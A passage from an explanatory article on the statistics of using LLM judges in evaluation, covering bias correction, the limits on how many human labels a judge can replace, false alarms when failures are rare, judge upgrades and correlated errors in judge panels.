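The correction with error rates comes last because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's errors, when they could also be used to estimate the pass rate directly.

Unlike prediction-powered inference, the correction with error rates can use old labels. Suppose the 200 labels come from an earlier system with a true pass rate of 50%. The judge would pass 62.5% of those answers, so prediction-powered inference would subtract 12.5 points from the new system's 82% and give 69.5% instead of 80%. The correction with error rates would still give 80% if the judge's error rates hadn't changed. But Fiedler's results show that these rates can change a lot from one model to another, so it is safer to label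 new answers from each system and use PPI++ when the budget allows.

Even a sound formula can give unreliable intervals when the sample is very small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) therefore tests such methods on simulated judges. It varies the judge's bias, the sample size and the number of labels together, because some failures appear only under certain combinations of these conditions.

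### How many labels a judge can save

There is a limit to how much any such correction can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, $n$ labels are worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. In the example above, $\rho^2$ is about 0.46, so 200 labels do the work of about 370.

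They then showed that $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the evaluated model is right. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge grades 88% of its answers correctly, the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it produces. This limit is a problem for testing new models, which are often better than the available judges.

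In experiments, the savings stayed below a factor of two on MT-Bench. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, they exceeded two only when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are out of date, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

The limit of two doesn't apply when grading is much easier than answering, as it can be with a good reference answer. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. The proof also assumes that people label a random sample of the evaluated model's answers, so the limit doesn't cover methods that reuse error rates from another model. But those methods rely on the assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology test.

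Dorner and colleagues explain why high agreement with people doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of answers, its errors could all raise or all lower a system's score, shifting it by up to 15 points. If one system's score rises and another's falls, the judge could rank them in the wrong order even though their true scores are almost 30 points apart. A weak judge that grades by its own answers can also reverse a ranking, because it marks the better model wrong on every question that the model gets right and the judge gets wrong.

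### False alarms when failures are rare

Developers also use judges to search for rare failures, such as a chatbot mishandling a message about self-harm. What matters then is precision, the share of flagged answers that really are failures. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are failures, $c$ the share of failures that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of good answers that it flags by mistake, then

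$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a failure, and the judge flags 95% of failures and 1% of good answers. Among 100,000 answers, it flags 95 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 good answers, so only 8.7% of its flags are correct. Catching every failure would raise that share only to 9.1%, while reducing the share of good answers it flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

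MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had this problem on a large scale. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 2.5 million evaluations over six months that produced about 140,000 flags. A second model re-examined the flags and failed to confirm 94% of them.

The company changed 21 judges, each of which checks for one kind of failure. It chose the best judge model for each task and, for most judges, required several runs of the same model to agree before flagging an answer. It also softened many rubrics so that small or debatable faults no longer counted. The sycophancy judge, for example, had flagged any response with three phrases of praise close together, even if the praise was specific and came with corrections.

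On 2,482 artificial test cases, the results were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 49% |

To check that the softer judges still caught serious failures, the team wrote 570 obvious ones. The new judges caught all of them.

The improvement is large enough to be real, but the 49% is probably too optimistic for other data. The team tuned the judges on the same cases it used to measure them, and it checked the flags more thoroughly after the changes than before. The judges for malformed and truncated responses produced 30 of the 43 correct flags. The other judges were right on only 13 of their 58 flags, or 22%. The results on obvious failures also don't show how many moderate failures the judges now miss. Rohlfs and colleagues accept that risk because a separate system screens messages in real time, and they advise against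 using their rule for real-time screening.

### Replacing the judge

At MagicSchool, a provider's upgrade of the judge model lowered the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day. The team had to investigate to confirm that the products hadn't become worse.

Improving the judge can make the system it grades appear to get worse. In the earlier example, raising the judge's specificity from 0.70 to 0.90 lowers the observed pass rate from 82% to 78%, although the answers are the same. Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that changing the judge would probably affect absolute scores more than pairwise results.

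In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested two kinds of judge upgrade on four datasets with human labels: larger models (Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters) and newer releases (four successive versions of MiniMax's M2). Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring versions, only two showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Both were between the smallest Qwen3 model and the next size up. In one of them, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7% on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading answer pairs. On another dataset, the largest Qwen3 was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%).

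Two judges with similar accuracy can be wrong about different answers and favour different systems, so they aren't interchangeable. Stronger judges were less biased, but the newest MiniMax model still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places.

Developers should therefore keep the judge on a fixed version where they can, and retest it on a human-labelled set after every change. If they switch judges, they also need to regrade the older systems before comparing scores. Regular checks are worthwhile even without a planned upgrade, because providers sometimes change hosted models without announcing it, as Norman and colleagues note in their audit. Developers also need new human labels when they train a model against a judge, since this can raise the model's scores without improving its answers.

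### Panels of judges

If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote of five runs is right 94% of the time. But runs of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues measured this with a correlation that is 0 for independent errors and 1 if all runs are always right or wrong together. On LLMBar, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax. With a correlation of 0.7, their formula predicts that five votes would raise accuracy only from 80% to about 81%.

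On LLMBar, the formula predicted a panel's accuracy well, typically missing by 0.8 percentage points, while a prediction that assumed independent errors missed by 7.8. However, the paper's own example is a poor illustration of how much correlation reduces a good judge's gain from extra votes, because the judge in it is wrong more than half of the time. Independent votes should make such a judge less accurate, but the smallest Qwen3 rose slightly, from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

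Mixing different models didn't make the errors independent either. These panels also did worse than independent votes would be expected to, perhaps because all the judges received the same prompt.

Debates between two judges changed the results much more. Pairing the smallest Qwen3 with a stronger model raised the accuracy of the final verdict by about 30 percentage points over the first round. But when the program couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A and didn't log how often this happened. Some of the gain may therefore come from unreadable first-round verdicts.

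MagicSchool's unanimity rule instead removes false alarms that appear in only some runs, but it can't remove a mistake that the judge makes every time. Before using several votes, a developer can run the judge repeatedly on the labelled set and count how many of its errors recur.
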